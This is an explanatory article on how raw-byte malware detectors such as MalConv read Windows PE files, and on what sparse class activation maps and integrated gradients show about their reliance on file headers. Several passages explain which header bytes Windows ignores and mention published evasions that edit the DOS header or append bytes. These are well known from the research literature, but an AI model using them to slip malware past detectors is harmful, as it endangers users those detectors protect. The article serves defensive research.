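# Attribution evidence that raw-byte malware detectors rely on file headers

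## How a Windows executable is laid out and how MalConv reads it

Malware detection means telling harmful programs from harmless ones. Antivirus products do much of this through static analysis, which inspects the file on disk before the program runs. Traditional static detectors look for signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of malware. Later ones apply machine learning to features that experts have chosen, such as the list of system functions a program imports. In the late 2010s, researchers began to train neural networks that read the file's raw bytes instead of expert-chosen features.

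Nobody chooses the features that a raw-byte malware detector uses, so researchers have had to measure afterwards which bytes its verdicts depend on. Several studies found that the verdicts depend heavily on the file headers, the part at the start of the file that describes the program to Windows, and little on the code that does the damage. Whether that is a defect depends partly on what the headers contain, which of their bytes Windows uses, and how the network reads a file. Most of the evidence concerns MalConv, a network that Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017).

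### From the first byte to the last

Windows programs and libraries come in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Microsoft has used since Windows 3.1 and has revised several times without changing its core design (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, *Lost in the Loader*, 2021). A PE file consists of headers followed by sections. The loader, the part of Windows that starts programs, uses the headers to determine which parts of the file go where in memory. It does not copy the file from front to back, so, as *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes, some bytes don't affect how the program runs.

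The table shows the layout of a small 32-bit program with five sections. The last column covers only whether the program still runs. In a digitally signed file, changing almost any byte also invalidates the signature.

| Part | First byte | Size in bytes | Can its bytes change freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS header | 0 | 64 | 58 of the 64 |
| DOS stub | 64 | 64 | Yes |
| PE signature | 128 | 4 | No |
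| COFF header | 132 | 20 | A few fields |
| Optional header | 152 | 224 | A few fields |
| Section table | 376 | 200 | Section names |
| Filler | 576 | 448 | Usually |
| First section, normally code | 1,024 | Varies | Only the slack bytes |

The DOS header is a leftover from MS-DOS, the system that preceded Windows. A 2002 MSDN Magazine article on the format described only two of its values as important. One is the opening pair of bytes, "MZ", the initials of the MS-DOS architect Mark Zbikowski. The other is a four-byte pointer at offset 0x3C (60 in decimal) that gives the position of the PE header. Windows does not load a file without "MZ", and it cannot find the rest of the headers if the pointer is wrong. The 58 bytes between these two values hold MS-DOS settings that modern Windows ignores. Nisi and colleagues decompiled the loaders of Windows XP, 7 and 10 and wrote out their checks as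 formal constraints. They also describe the DOS header as serving only to locate the PE header.

The DOS stub follows the DOS header. It is a tiny MS-DOS program that prints a message that the file needs Windows. Windows never runs the stub, and its contents can be anything.

The PE header begins with a required signature, the letters "PE" followed by two zero bytes. Next is the COFF (Common Object File Format) header. Kaitai Struct's *Microsoft PE (Portable Executable) file format*, a machine-readable description of the format, lists seven fields in this header, totaling 20 bytes: the processor type, the number of sections, a timestamp, two fields about debugging symbols, the size of the optional header, and a set of flags. The loader needs the processor type, the section count, the size field and some of the flags. The timestamp and symbol fields hold information about how the program was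 built and don't affect whether an ordinary program starts.

Despite its name, the optional header is required in every program. It takes up 224 bytes in a 32-bit program and 240 in a 64-bit one. Its fields include the address of the first instruction to run, the program's preferred position in memory, the alignment of sections, the amount of memory to reserve and the version of the linker, the tool that assembled the file. The header ends with the data directories, normally 16 entries of 8 bytes each, which give the address and size of tables elsewhere in the file. For example, the import table lists the Windows libraries and functions that the program uses.

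Most of these fields affect whether or how the loader runs a program, but the official specification does not reliably show which ones. It describes one pair of fields as the operating system version that the program requires, yet Nisi and colleagues found that none of the three loaders checks them. The loaders do require a neighbouring pair, the subsystem version, to fall within a certain range. Some checks also differ between Windows versions. Windows 7 rejects a program whose preferred memory address is zero, while Windows XP and Windows 10 accept it.

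The header ends with the section table, which has one 40-byte entry per section (McMaster University, *A.2 Section table*). Each entry gives the section's name, its position and size on disk and in memory, and its permissions, such as whether the processor may execute its contents. The positions, sizes and permissions must fit the contents, but the name makes no difference to Windows. MSDN Magazine remarks that a section called FOOBAR is as valid as one called .text. In practice, compilers follow convention, and Anderson and Roth (2018) observe in *EMBER* that the standard names are overwhelmingly common.

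The sections hold the program itself. The code section, usually .text, contains the machine instructions; .data and .rdata hold variables and constants; .rsrc holds resources such as icons and menus. Changing a byte in these sections can break the program. Many programs, harmful and harmless, are packed, meaning a tool has compressed or encrypted most of the contents and the program unpacks itself when it starts. The file on disk then contains few readable instructions, which complicates any claim about "the code". UPX, a popular packer, puts the compressed material into a section called UPX1.

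Each section on disk typically starts at a multiple of 512 bytes, so the end of a section usually contains filler, called slack bytes. Anderson and Roth describe a sample file whose code section has 3,270 bytes of content but takes up 3,584 bytes on disk, which leaves 314 bytes of slack. The program normally doesn't use these bytes when it runs, so they can be changed freely.

Anything after the last section is the overlay. Debugging information and digital signatures often sit there, and some installers keep their payload there and read it back from disk. Windows does not load the overlay as part of the program, so appended bytes normally do not change its behaviour. In the rare case that the header declares a section alignment smaller than a memory page, however, all three loaders that Nisi and colleagues examined copied the entire file into memory unchanged.

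Researchers draw the header's boundaries in different places. The term "PE header" is most useful when it covers the signature, the COFF header, the optional header and the section table together. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) counts the section table as part of the optional header, while *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) lists the PE header, the optional header and the section table as three separate parts. A percentage for "the header" therefore needs a stated definition before it can be compared with another.

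### How MalConv turns bytes into a verdict

Only the DOS header has a fixed place in a Windows executable. The PE header can sit anywhere the DOS header's pointer indicates, and the sections can come in almost any order as long as the addresses agree. A detector that looked for a pattern only at a given offset would fail when a compiler arranged the file differently. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* therefore describes a network that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The network processes a file in five steps.

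MalConv accepts at most 2 MB, or 2,097,152 bytes. It truncates longer files and fills shorter ones with a padding symbol, so an empty file becomes all padding. Bytes have values from 0 to 255, and the padding symbol has the value 256, which keeps it distinct from any real byte.

**Embedding the bytes.** A lookup table replaces each of the 257 possible symbols with eight numbers that the network learns during training. The network uses these instead of the raw values because byte values are labels more than quantities. The value 77 may be the letter M in one place and part of a machine instruction in another, and it is no more similar to 78 than to 200. Raw values would wrongly imply that bytes with close values are similar.

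**Comparing windows with filters.** MalConv then cuts the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes. After embedding, each window is a list of 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers. A filter is a list of 4,000 weights, and its response to a window is the weighted sum of the window's numbers, which is high when the window contains the pattern the filter has learned. This operation is called convolution. The filter width and the stride, the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next, are both 500 bytes, so the windows do not overlap.

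The convolution is also gated. MalConv has 128 filters, and each has a partner of the same size that acts as a volume control. If zⱼ stands for the embedded contents of window j, the response of filter k is

hⱼₖ = (wₖ · zⱼ + bₖ) × σ(vₖ · zⱼ + cₖ)

where wₖ and bₖ are the weights and offset of the filter, vₖ and cₖ those of its partner, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A partner output near 0 silences the filter for that window, and one near 1 lets its response through.

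MalConv then applies **global max-pooling**, which keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, pₖ = maxⱼ hⱼₖ. This reduces a file of any length to 128 numbers. Raff's team also tried averaging the responses, but it worked less well. Many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging over thousands of windows dilutes their signal.

A dense layer, which connects every input to every output, weights the 128 numbers and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. MalConv classifies the file as malware if the score is 0.5 or higher and as benign otherwise.

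The network is small. The filters and their partners have 2 × 128 × 4,000 = 1,024,000 weights, and the other layers add comparatively few. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) likewise gives about one million parameters. The 2017 paper gives 134,632, which does not fit the layer sizes it describes.

The input was enormous for its time, so memory limits shaped much of the design. Wide filters with an equally wide stride reduced the number of intermediate results, but training still needed 128 GB of graphics memory. The team also tried networks of up to 13 convolutional layers, which performed worse. After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malware and on benign files) of 90.9% on 77,349 test files from the same supplier. Its AUC was 98.2%,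 meaning that a randomly chosen malware file scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 98% of the time.

### How many windows count

Dividing the 2,097,152-byte input into 500-byte windows gives 4,194 full windows and a remainder of 152 bytes. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, count the remainder as a window, for a total of 4,195. Each of the 128 filters keeps only its highest-scoring window, so at most 128 windows can contribute to the final score, which is about 3% of them, or 64,000 bytes. The number is often smaller because several filters can select the same window. A window that no filter selects contributes nothing to the score, but changing its bytes could cause a filter to select it, and some evasions depend on this.

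The headers occupy very few of these windows. In the 32-bit program from the table, the first 500 bytes contain the DOS header, the stub, the signature, the COFF header, the whole optional header and the first three entries of the section table. The second window contains the remaining entries, followed by filler. The third starts with 24 bytes of filler and continues with 476 bytes of code. Programs with more sections have longer headers. For example, a 64-bit program with eight sections and a standard stub needs a 712-byte header. A header of 700 to 1,000 bytes ends inside the second window, and one that the linker has padded to 1,024 extends 24 bytes into the third.

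So the header, which describes the rest of the PE file, fits in two or three of the 4,195 windows. If the 128 winning places were spread evenly over a full 2 MB file, the header would get less than 0.1 of a place on average. Any substantial share would therefore be far more than the header's size predicts.

Few files are that large, however, and small ones have fewer distinct windows competing. The sample file that Anderson and Roth describe is 33,334 bytes long and fills 67 windows, the last only partly. The other 4,128 windows contain only padding and all produce the same response, so they effectively compete as one. Because there are more filters than distinct windows, every part of the file could produce the highest response for some filter. The headers take up three of the 67 windows, and the code section takes up about eight if it directly follows them.

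MalConv's 500-byte windows do not line up with the 512-byte grid on which linkers place sections, so a single window can contain the end of one part of the file and the beginning of another. In the later evidence, a winning "header window" may therefore include some code. Raff and colleagues switched to 512-byte windows in 2020, noting that several groups had found powers of two to work better.

The other consequence is that each filter response depends on only one window. Raff and colleagues give the example of a program that uses encryption, which might be ransomware but is less suspicious if it never accesses the file system. The evidence on these two points may be far apart in the file, and MalConv cannot learn how one should change the meaning of the other. A header, unlike code, summarizes the whole program in a few hundred adjacent bytes, which a single filter can cover.

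### Two other networks that recur in the evidence

Much of the attribution work uses a smaller MalConv. Anderson and Roth published EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million PE files, along with a trained MalConv that takes 1 MB of input instead of 2 MB. According to the accompanying notes (copied on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the user cycloevan), the input was reduced because of the memory limits of a common graphics card. A 1 MB input has 2,098 windows, and at most 128 of them, about 6%, can be winners. In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues examined this model, and in 2025, Perasso and colleagues used a 1 MB MalConv trained on EMBER.

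Johns proposed the other network, which is deeper. Coull and Gardner, at the security company FireEye, studied essentially the same design in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019). It takes in only the first 100 KB of a file and embeds each byte as ten numbers. Five convolutional layers follow, alternating with pooling layers, and a single dense layer then classifies the file. The first layer has 96 filters that are 11 bytes wide and move forward one byte at a time, which gives 102,390 positions in the input. MalConv compares each filter with a whole 500-byte window, whereas this network detects short fragments and combines them into larger patterns layer by layer. The short input also favours the front of the file, since a 1,024-byte header makes up 1% of 100 KB but only 0.05% of 2 MB.

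### What an attribution is

Some detectors are simple enough to explain without a special method. Anderson and Roth describe a malware classifier, released by Adobe, that used a decision tree over seven features, including the number of sections and the size of the resources. Anyone can follow the branches of such a tree and see which feature determined the classification. Linear models are nearly as easy to explain, since each feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

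An analyst cannot tell why MalConv flagged a particular file by inspecting its weights. The model takes as input the bytes at two million numbered positions, and the meaning of a position varies between files. For example, byte 400 may belong to the section table in one file and to the optional header in another. MalConv then processes these bytes through a million weights, gates and a pooling step to produce a score.

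Attribution methods attempt to explain the network's score for a single file by assigning each input byte a number for its contribution, positive if the byte pushed the score towards malware and negative if it pushed it towards benign. A contribution has to be measured relative to something, so many methods compare the file with a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of information. For these networks, the baseline is usually an empty file made up only of padding symbols.

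Suppose the empty file scores 0.1 and a suspicious program scores 0.9. An attribution method that divides the whole difference of 0.8 among the program's bytes might give 0.5 to the headers, 0.2 to the code section and 0.1 to everything else. Single bytes mean little to a human reader, but a PE parser can identify which part of the file each one belongs to, so the attributions can be added up by part. A part's region share is its fraction of the total attribution. Here the headers' share is 62.5% and the code section's is 25%.

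MalConv was originally meant to handle long inputs, consider the file as a whole, and provide explanations. Explanations matter because an analyst may need more than ten hours to work through one suspicious program and would like to know where to start. Coull and Gardner asked more broadly what such networks learn, so that they could judge how well the networks will cope with new malware and how easily an attacker could evade them. Two detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in these respects if one relies on instructions that the malware needs and the other on bytes that anybody can overwrite.

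Attributions are easier to interpret in parts of a PE file than in a photograph, where people can argue about whether the background should matter. In a PE file, 58 bytes of the DOS header have no effect when the program runs on modern Windows, so attribution on those bytes cannot reflect the program's behaviour. It can still reflect the file's origin, such as the tool that built it. An attribution describes the network's dependence on a byte, but judging whether that dependence is sensible requires other evidence.

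## Which parts of the file survive MalConv's pooling layer

The first attribution evidence for MalConv came from the team that built it. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* includes a short analysis of which windows the global max-pooling step selects, and roughly 60% of the selections came from the header.

### Tracing each filter to its winning window

The method adapts the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Their networks average each filter's responses over the whole picture, multiply each average by a weight and add up the results to get a score for each class, such as "cat". These steps are all sums, so the score splits neatly by position. Up to a constant factor, the contribution of position j to class c is

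M(c, j) = Σₖ w(c, k) × hⱼₖ

where hⱼₖ is the response of filter k at position j and w(c, k) is the weight between filter k and class c. Laid over the picture, these values form a heat map of the regions that speak for the class.

In MalConv, a window contributes to this sum only through the filters for which it has the highest activation, so most of the roughly 4,200 windows in a 2 MB program score exactly zero. Raff's team called the result a sparse class activation map, or sparse-CAM, and considered the sparsity critical because nobody could examine all two million bytes.

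Suppose a file has four windows (one of header, two of code and one of icons) and the network has two filters. The first filter's responses to the windows, in order, are 5, 1, 2 and 0, and the second's are 0, 1, 3 and 2. Max-pooling keeps the 5 from the header and the 3 from the second code window. If the filters' weights towards "malicious" are 0.4 and −0.2, the header contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 to the malicious score and the second code window contributes 3 × −0.2 = −0.6. The first code window and the icons contribute nothing.

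Unlike methods that compare a file with a baseline, this one identifies exactly which windows supplied the 128 numbers. Raff and colleagues relied on the same fact in 2020 to reduce the memory needed for training by a factor of 116. Their program finds those windows, copies them into a much shorter sequence and runs the network on that. The output and gradients are the same as for the full file.

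### The count on 224 files

Raff's team trained MalConv on files from an antivirus company. To see what the network had learned that carried over to unfamiliar data, they picked 224 files at random from a test set drawn from other sources. That set contained 43,967 malware files from the VirusShare repository and 21,854 benign files from a clean Windows installation with some common applications. They then used a PE parser to identify which part of the file each window that survived pooling came from.

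The table gives their counts, with the shares worked out and some sections combined. Some programs name their code section CODE instead of .text.

| Part of the file | Malicious activations | Share | Benign activations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE header | 15,871 | 60.5% | 11,183 | 58.0% |
| .text and CODE | 3,493 | 13.3% | 2,919 | 15.1% |
| .rsrc | 3,315 | 12.6% | 2,653 | 13.8% |
| .data and .rdata | 1,052 | 4.0% | 666 | 3.5% |
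| UPX1 | 697 | 2.7% | 596 | 3.1% |
| .reloc | 214 | 0.8% | 77 | 0.4% |
| All other parts | 1,590 | 6.1% | 1,196 | 6.2% |
| Total | 26,232 | | 19,290 | |

The code sections got about a quarter as many activations as the header. Counting the packed contents in UPX1 as code raises the code's share to 16% of the malicious activations and 18% of the benign ones.

The header's 15,871 malicious activations average 71 per file, but a typical header fits in two or three windows. The table must therefore count each filter's maximum in each file separately, even when several filters peak in the same window. Dozens of filters must have peaked in the same few hundred bytes.

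The header's share of the bytes is far smaller than its share of the activations. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the 224 files, but other collections offer a rough guide. *Echelon* (Durai Raju and Wang, 2021) used two sets of Windows programs, all smaller than 1 MB, averaging 0.41 and 0.33 MB. A 1,024-byte header makes up about 0.25% of the first average and 0.3% of the second. At those sizes, 58% to 61% of the activations would be around 200 times the header's share of the bytes. The ratio is lower for small files. In the 33,334-byte sample file from the previous section, the headers take up three of 67 windows, or 4.5%, and 60% of the activations would be about 13 times that.

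### Good news in 2017

Raff's team presented the figure as progress, although today it reads like a warning. They wrote that "only" 58% to 61% of the information MalConv used came from the header, whereas earlier models built on byte n-grams had obtained almost all of theirs there. NVIDIA's blog post about the same work, *Malware Detection in Executables Using Neural Networks*, reported that 39% to 42% of the most important features lay outside the header. Both accounts cited the activations in code and data sections as a sign that the network had learned from more of the program.

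A byte n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes, and an n-gram model checks which of a fixed list of such runs occur in a file. In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) took the 200,000 six-byte runs that occurred in the most training files and used a linear model to select among them. With the antivirus company's data, the first runs selected were mostly pieces of text such as "KERNEL32.DLL", the name of a Windows library. With benign files taken mainly from Windows itself, the model selected pieces of "Microsoft Corporation".

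The 2016 evidence about the header is weaker than the 2017 paper implies. Raff and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" the n-grams got most of their generalizable information from the PE header and from plain text in the file, but they did not count n-grams by region. They measured how random the bytes around each n-gram looked, and up to 74% of the n-grams were in surroundings typical of machine code, which may have been packed or encrypted. When they joined neighbouring n-grams into longer sequences, about 17% of the sequences were text, 43% were simple patterns, such as long runs of the values 0 and 255, and the remaining 40% could not be identified. Library names belong to the import table, which the header points to but which normally sits in one of the sections. "Almost all" and 58–61% are therefore not directly comparable, because the first is based on a suspicion about headers and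 text, and the second is a count of windows in the header alone.

The test results give the optimistic reading some independent support. In the first round, with 400,000 training files, MalConv reached an AUC of 95.8% on the antivirus company's test files, compared with 91.4% for a network that read only the header. On the other test set the gap was small, 98.5% compared with 97.7%. Reading the rest of the file helped, but much of the signal was already in the header.

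### The same figure as a weakness

A year later, Suciu and colleagues cited the 2017 paper for the claim that the leading bytes of a file, especially the PE headers, influence the verdict most. They were studying evasion, and an attacker can target a concentration of influence, so they had reason to test whether header bytes from benign programs could offset the evidence in a malicious one. Demetrio and colleagues, who attributed MalConv's score to individual bytes, also treated the weight on the header as a vulnerability.

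Neither interpretation follows from the count alone. A 60% share is low compared with nearly 100%, but high relative to the header's size. The 2017 paper compared MalConv with older detectors, while Suciu's team asked what an attacker could exploit.

Suciu's team also recorded where MalConv's winning windows lay in 200 random malware files. The first 1,000 windows, which cover 0.5 MB, supplied 79% of the selected features. The team concluded that anything added at the end of a file would have to outweigh a large amount of evidence near the front.

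This result does not confirm the header finding, because half a megabyte is several hundred times the size of a header and usually includes code, data and resources as well. Also, 55% of the files were smaller than 0.5 MB, so all of their content lay in the first 1,000 windows.

A rough estimate for the larger files assumes that every file has equal weight and that no winners fall in the padding after the end of a small file. The small files then account for 55 of the 79 percentage points, and the other 45% of files account for the remaining 24. This puts about 53% of the larger files' winners (24 divided by 45) in the first 0.5 MB. If winners were spread evenly, that share would be half in a 1 MB file and a quarter in a 2 MB file. Winners in the larger files may therefore be somewhat concentrated near the front, but much less than the 79% figure suggests. The header is only part of the first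 0.5 MB, so on the same assumptions it had at most about half of the winners in these files.

### Why the two totals add up to too much

With 128 filters and 224 files, there are 128 × 224 = 28,672 winning places. According to the 2017 paper, the sign of the activation map determines whether a region counts as malicious or benign. If every winner had one sign and was counted once, the two totals in the table could not add up to more than 28,672. Each total is below that number, but together they come to 45,522.

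The NVIDIA post offers a likely explanation. It describes two maps per file, one for each class, and each map covers the winning windows of all the filters. In the formula for class activation maps, a filter has a separate weight for each class, so a window counts as evidence for both classes if both of its filter's weights are positive. Assuming that the parser assigned each winner to a single part of the file, at least 45,522 − 28,672 = 16,850 winners appear in both columns, which is at least 87% of the benign activations.

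The similar header shares, 60.5% and 58.0%, describe largely the same winners, so they are not independent findings. Many of those winners may also have had little effect on the verdict, which depends on the difference between the two class scores. For example, a filter with a weight of 0.4 towards malicious and 0.3 towards benign counts once in each column, but it raises the malicious score relative to the benign score by only 0.1 times its response.

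The double counting also undercuts a conclusion that Raff's team drew about packing. Many detectors wrongly learn to equate "packed" with "malicious". Raff's team thought MalConv may have avoided this mistake because UPX1 appeared in both the benign and malicious columns of the table. But all 596 benign activations in UPX1 could also be counted in the malicious column, so the table doesn't show whether MalConv avoided the mistake.

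Separating the files by class, instead of the maps, would be more informative, and Durai Raju and Wang did this with their own MalConv. They looked at the training files that the network had classified as benign, including malware it had missed. For each section name, they divided the average number of winners in the missed malware by the average number in the truly benign files. A ratio near 1 means that the section averages about as many winners in one class as in the other, however many that is. They then trained a second network only on sections with ratios far from 1, such as CODE and UPX1, to catch the malware that the first had missed.

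The first network detected 89.0% of malware in the larger dataset, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Adding a second network that took as input only the winning 500-byte blocks from the chosen sections raised detection to 92.9%. Also giving the second network each block's section as input raised detection to 94.0%. When the second network instead took the winning blocks from all sections, the false alarm rate rose to 3.0%. So a section can supply the winning block for many filters without helping much to separate malware from benign files. The 2017 table doesn't include this kind of ratio for the header.

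### Strength and resolution

Counting also ignores how much each winning window contributed to the score. In the four-window example, the header and the code each have one activation, but the header's contribution is more than three times as large. The sparse-CAM contains these magnitudes, but the published table counts only nonzero entries. The header's 60% of activations could correspond to much more or much less than 60% of the score, so the paper's claim about the share of "information" is too strong. The count also doesn't show how close the runner-up was. If another window produces almost the same response, removing the winner would barely change the filter's output.

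The sparse-CAM also cannot show which bytes within a window a filter depends on. A filter that selects a file's first window might depend on the subsystem version, which the operating system checks, or on the 58 bytes of the DOS header that the operating system ignores. The table has no separate entry for the DOS header, and windows this wide would make such an entry unreliable.

The paper does not give its rule for classifying windows that straddle two parts of the file. Classifying each window by its first byte would make the table overstate the header's share. In a program with a 1,024-byte header, for example, the third window would count as header, although 95% of it is normally code.

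Narrower filters reduce both problems, so Coull and Gardner could examine 11-byte fragments in the first layer of their deeper network. Locating the influential bytes more precisely in MalConv requires a method that assigns a value to every byte, such as integrated gradients, which Demetrio and colleagues used in 2019 and Perasso and colleagues used in 2025.

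## Integrated gradients: the 2019 finding and the 2025 re-measurement

In 2019, Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients to attribute MalConv's score to single bytes instead of whole windows. They concluded that the COFF and optional headers outweighed every other part of the file. In 2025, Perasso and colleagues, including Demetrio, applied the same method to 420 files and found about half of the attribution in the code section. The two teams measured different regions and added up the attributions in different ways, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

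### Adding up gradients along a path

A gradient measures how fast the network's score changes when one input changes slightly, so it is a poor measure of an input's importance where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise. A malware detector that is almost certain of its verdict has a similar problem, because the function that maps its output to between 0 and 1 is nearly flat at both ends.

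Integrated gradients, the method they introduced, starts at a baseline and moves in a straight line to the actual input, collecting gradients on the way. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of the i-th input value is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front of it is the distance that value i travels. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise.

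The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by the total change in its input. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the total change in the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning.

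In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each point takes one run of the network and one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the score difference and using more points if they don't. Neither malware team reports the result of this check. Perasso and colleagues used 50 points.

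Demetrio and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because the method takes little computation. Shapley values, by contrast, average over the possible orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. Following just one order byte by byte through a 1 MB file would take about a million runs of the model.

Completeness fixes the total attribution, but different paths between the same two endpoints can divide that total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, which is a good reason to use it. But in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that other paths are defensible under different requirements. In their view, an attribution has meaning only relative to the baseline, the path and the other choices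 behind it.

### There is no halfway point between two bytes

For a photograph with a black baseline, the integrated gradients path runs through darker versions of the same picture. Bytes have no equivalent intermediate versions, because their values are only labels. For example, the midpoint between the letter M (77) and the padding symbol (256) is 166.5, which is not a byte.

MalConv's embedding avoids this problem because it represents each byte value as eight learned numbers, so the path can run from the numbers for padding to the numbers for M. Integrated gradients then produces eight attributions per byte, or about 8.4 million for a 1 MB input. Demetrio and colleagues took the mean of the eight and kept its sign. Using the mean instead of the sum divides every byte's attribution by eight, which doesn't affect how bytes compare with each other.

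Combining the eight values differently can change that comparison. If four are +0.001 and four are −0.001, their mean is zero, but their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is not, because squaring removes the signs.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested how much such details matter. They added artificial words to the training texts of two language networks, BERT and an LSTM, and made those words determine the label. The networks then classified new texts containing the words with almost perfect accuracy, so the team knew which words an attribution method should rank highest. For BERT, ranking words by the norm of their plain gradients put 87% to 100% of the planted words at the top, depending on the dataset. Ranking them by the mean of the same gradients put only 34% to 46% there.

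Integrated gradients also gave uneven results in this test. With padding as the baseline, it found nearly all of the single planted words in the LSTM. In BERT, it found 79% of them in short film reviews but only 28% in long ones. With mask symbols as the baseline, it found 99% in the long reviews. These results don't carry over to MalConv, which is neither a BERT nor an LSTM, but they show that a method can work well on one network and badly on another. Neither malware team ran a comparable test with planted bytes.

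The intermediate points on the path are also not real files. At the midpoint, every byte in the program is represented by a vector halfway between its own and the one for padding. MalConv was trained only on the 257 entries in its lookup table, so its training did not determine how it responds to mixtures of them. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a general weakness of straight-line paths that leave the region of the training data. The total attribution is still correct because it depends only on the endpoints, but the network's behaviour on these inputs affects how that total is divided among the bytes.

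Max-pooling complicates integrated gradients because the window with the largest response in the actual file may not have had the largest response along the whole path. Suppose that, for one filter, window A's response rises from 0 to 1 by the midpoint and then stays there, while window B's rises steadily from 0 to 1.25. Window A's response is larger until α reaches 0.8, where both equal 1. The pooled response therefore gains 1 through window A and only the last 0.25 through window B. Integrated gradients divides the credit in that ratio, although max-pooling selects only window B in the actual file. MalConv's gates can produce curves like A's because they may partly close as a window's contents fade in.

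A sparse class activation map would assign window A zero attribution for this filter. The two methods can therefore produce different attributions for the same file even if both are computed correctly, and the limit of 128 contributing windows does not apply to integrated gradients.

### Why the baseline is an empty file

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. Demetrio and colleagues considered an empty file and a file full of zero bytes. They chose the empty file because it got a null response from MalConv, while the network rated the all-zero file as malware with 20% confidence. With the empty file as the baseline, the attributions for a program that scores 0.9 add up to about 0.9, whereas they would add up to 0.7 with the all-zero file.

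The choice of baseline also affects which bytes can receive attribution. A byte that is the same in the program and the baseline does not change along the path between them, so its attribution is exactly zero. With an all-zero baseline, this would apply to every zero byte in the program. PE files contain many of these, in unused header fields and in slack, which linkers typically fill with zeros. If the baseline is an empty file, the same zeros differ from its padding and can receive attribution. Any result about slack therefore depends partly on the baseline.

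For some networks, padding is not a neutral input. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared two baselines for a language model, mask symbols and padding, at lengths of 25 to 100 symbols. The model's output was 0.05 to 0.08 for mask symbols and 0.69 to 1.12 for padding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the related objection that models trained to predict the next word never learned to treat padding as missing information.

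This objection applies less to MalConv. Files shorter than its input end in padding, so its training data included many windows of pure padding, and it responds to a window the same way regardless of the window's position. Perasso and colleagues also used the empty file for Coull and Gardner's deeper network, but do not report what score either network gave the empty file.

For a malware detector, a score near zero also means "confidently benign", whereas a neutral score would be 0.5. Attributions against the empty file therefore explain why a program looks more malicious than an empty file, which is useful when the program is malware. For a benign program that scores 0.02, however, the attributions add up to only about 0.02. They may all be tiny, or they may be large and cancel out, but either way they don't directly explain why the network considers the program harmless.

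*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) proposes taking baselines from the boundary between the classes, within the region the training data cover. For MalConv, this would mean a realistic input that scores 0.5. Neither malware study tried such a baseline, so their results don't show how much the region shares would change. Sarpong and Commey report that, in earlier work on other networks, two common baselines gave most features attributions with opposite signs.

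### Weight on bytes that Windows ignores

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the MalConv model released with EMBER. They began with the header of one malware file and coloured each byte by its attribution. Some bytes in the DOS header pushed the score towards malware and others towards benign, including some that Windows ignores.

The team argued that these ignored bytes should receive no attribution because they are the same in every Windows executable and so are typical of neither class. However, bytes shared by every program can still receive attribution when the baseline is an empty file, which lacks them. If such bytes added 0.2 to every score, they could not help separate malware from benign files, but integrated gradients would still assign them 0.2 in every program. The network may have learned to offset this constant elsewhere.

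Using real programs as baselines would remove the effect, since bytes that never vary would match the baseline and receive no attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of integrated gradients that does this by averaging over baselines drawn from the training data. Attribution on the DOS header against an empty file shows that the score depends on those bytes, but does not by itself show that MalConv has learned to associate particular values of them with malware. The 2019 team's other experiment is better evidence that the values matter, because most of the malware they tried evaded detection after they edited only the DOS header.

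Demetrio and colleagues then added up the attributions by region. They kept the signs, so positive and negative attributions within a region could cancel, and scaled the region totals so that their absolute values added up to 100%. The COFF and optional headers outweighed everything else, including the code section, which also had a large impact. Because the team counts the section table as part of the optional header, these two headers cover nearly all of the PE header. The text ranks the regions without stating percentages and appears to describe a single malware program.

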